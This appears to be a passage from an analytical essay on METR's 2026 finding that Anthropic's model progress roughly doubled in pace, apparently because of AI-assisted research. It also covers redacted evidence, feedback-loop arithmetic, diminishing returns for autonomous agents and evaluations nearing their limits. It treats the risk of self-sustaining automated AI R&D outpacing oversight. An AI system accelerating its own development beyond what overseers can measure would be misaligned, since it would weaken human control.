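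According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

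METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of it, and thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Researchers at Anthropic still mostly use AI as an assistant.

The estimate depends on the method of analysis and on which models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. METR suggested that this lower figure may arise because the scores of Anthropic's older models were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also noted that progress between 2023 and 2025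 may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, and METR attributes its own higher figure to newer models that the company had not yet released. The blogger thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Unreleased models may therefore explain why the highest public ECI score has kept climbing at roughly 14 points a year while METR sees an acceleration inside one company.

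A comparison of internal and public models is fair only if every model is dated the same way, either from the end of training or from release. Suppose progress is steady, but older models are dated from release and the newest from the end of training, three months before release. The last year of data would then contain 15 months of progress, so progress would seem 1.25 times as fast.

The public also has to take much of the assessment on trust. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up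 would help others speed up too. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

### Was it already a factor of two in August?

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic claimed a large speed-up from AI, but less than a twofold one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this claim with the private version of the report, which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the speed-up exceeded twofold. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

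KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

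The important result for the question of a stall is that every central estimate put the pace well above the old one. Whether the company was above or below two matters little, because the errors are too large to distinguish 1.9 from 2.1.

### Does a doubled pace mean that acceleration sustains itself?

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress. Suppose its strength is 0.5 and that growth in staff and compute would by itself improve algorithms by 1%. Better AI then adds another 0.5%, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%, twice the improvement without the loop. Progress fades if staff and compute stop growing. The strength of 0.56 in the original calibration would multiply progress by about 2.3, so METR's finding is consistent with the conclusion that the loop is below the threshold.

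Anthropic's outside inputs did not stay fixed, so its record cannot show what would happen if they did. METR's data also cover only about a year since the change. Such a year could have come from either a loop about to pass the threshold or one that had permanently settled at half strength.

We can also check whether the reported speed-ups are large enough to explain the change. If algorithmic efficiency used to triple each year while training compute grew fivefold, compute accounted for about 60% of the progress. If staff really are 12 times as productive and their work is a third of research effort, total effort is 2.3 times as large. If algorithms then improve 2.3 times as fast while compute grows as before, overall progress is about 1.5 times as fast, which is at the bottom of METR's interval for the index.

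Reaching 1.9 would require algorithms to improve more than three times as fast as before, with efficiency growing about 34-fold a year. If efficiency had been growing tenfold a year all along, algorithms would still need to improve 2.5 times as fast. AI may contribute more than this simple model allows, for example by creating training data. Some of the measured acceleration may also come from gains on easily checked tasks, which are weak evidence about the rest of AI research.

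Even so, most forecasts did not anticipate METR's finding. thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. If capability scores rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, a 1.9-fold pace is nearly halfway to a threefold pace in the first year, though at only one company.

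### Falling returns to automated optimisation

The evidence for a coming slowdown is strongest where AI agents work on their own. In METR's July 2026 study of the *expenditure horizon*, described in the last section, agents worked on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Cunningham and colleagues write that many people have informally noticed the same pattern, which Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty turned into an "apple-picking" model of AI research.

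Such a result can show that today's agents face diminishing returns, but not whether better models would make further progress. Suppose a training program has 100 possible improvements and today's agents can find 20 of them. With ten times the spending, they find the 20 sooner but never find the other 80, so the returns to spending fall to nothing. If next year's model can find 40, progress resumes. Chess programs behaved much like this, since each one gained less and less from faster hardware while new programs kept the ratings rising.

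The loop would stall only if the level at which the agents' progress stops no longer rose fast enough with new models. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with each generation of models and measure how much that level rises. The experiment also used only one small model, so it cannot show how well agents find improvements that help only in large training runs.

Results on other research skills are similarly uneven. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. People in one study rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. Another study followed four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both judgement and execution. According to McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important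 contributions to model training on its own.

These skills are getting harder to track. Anthropic quotes METR as saying that Mythos Preview's time horizon of "at least" 16 hours was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (20 November 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. If the tests reach their limits before progress slows or accelerates, either change could go unnoticed for some time.

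METR looked for obstacles to progress at Anthropic and saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.
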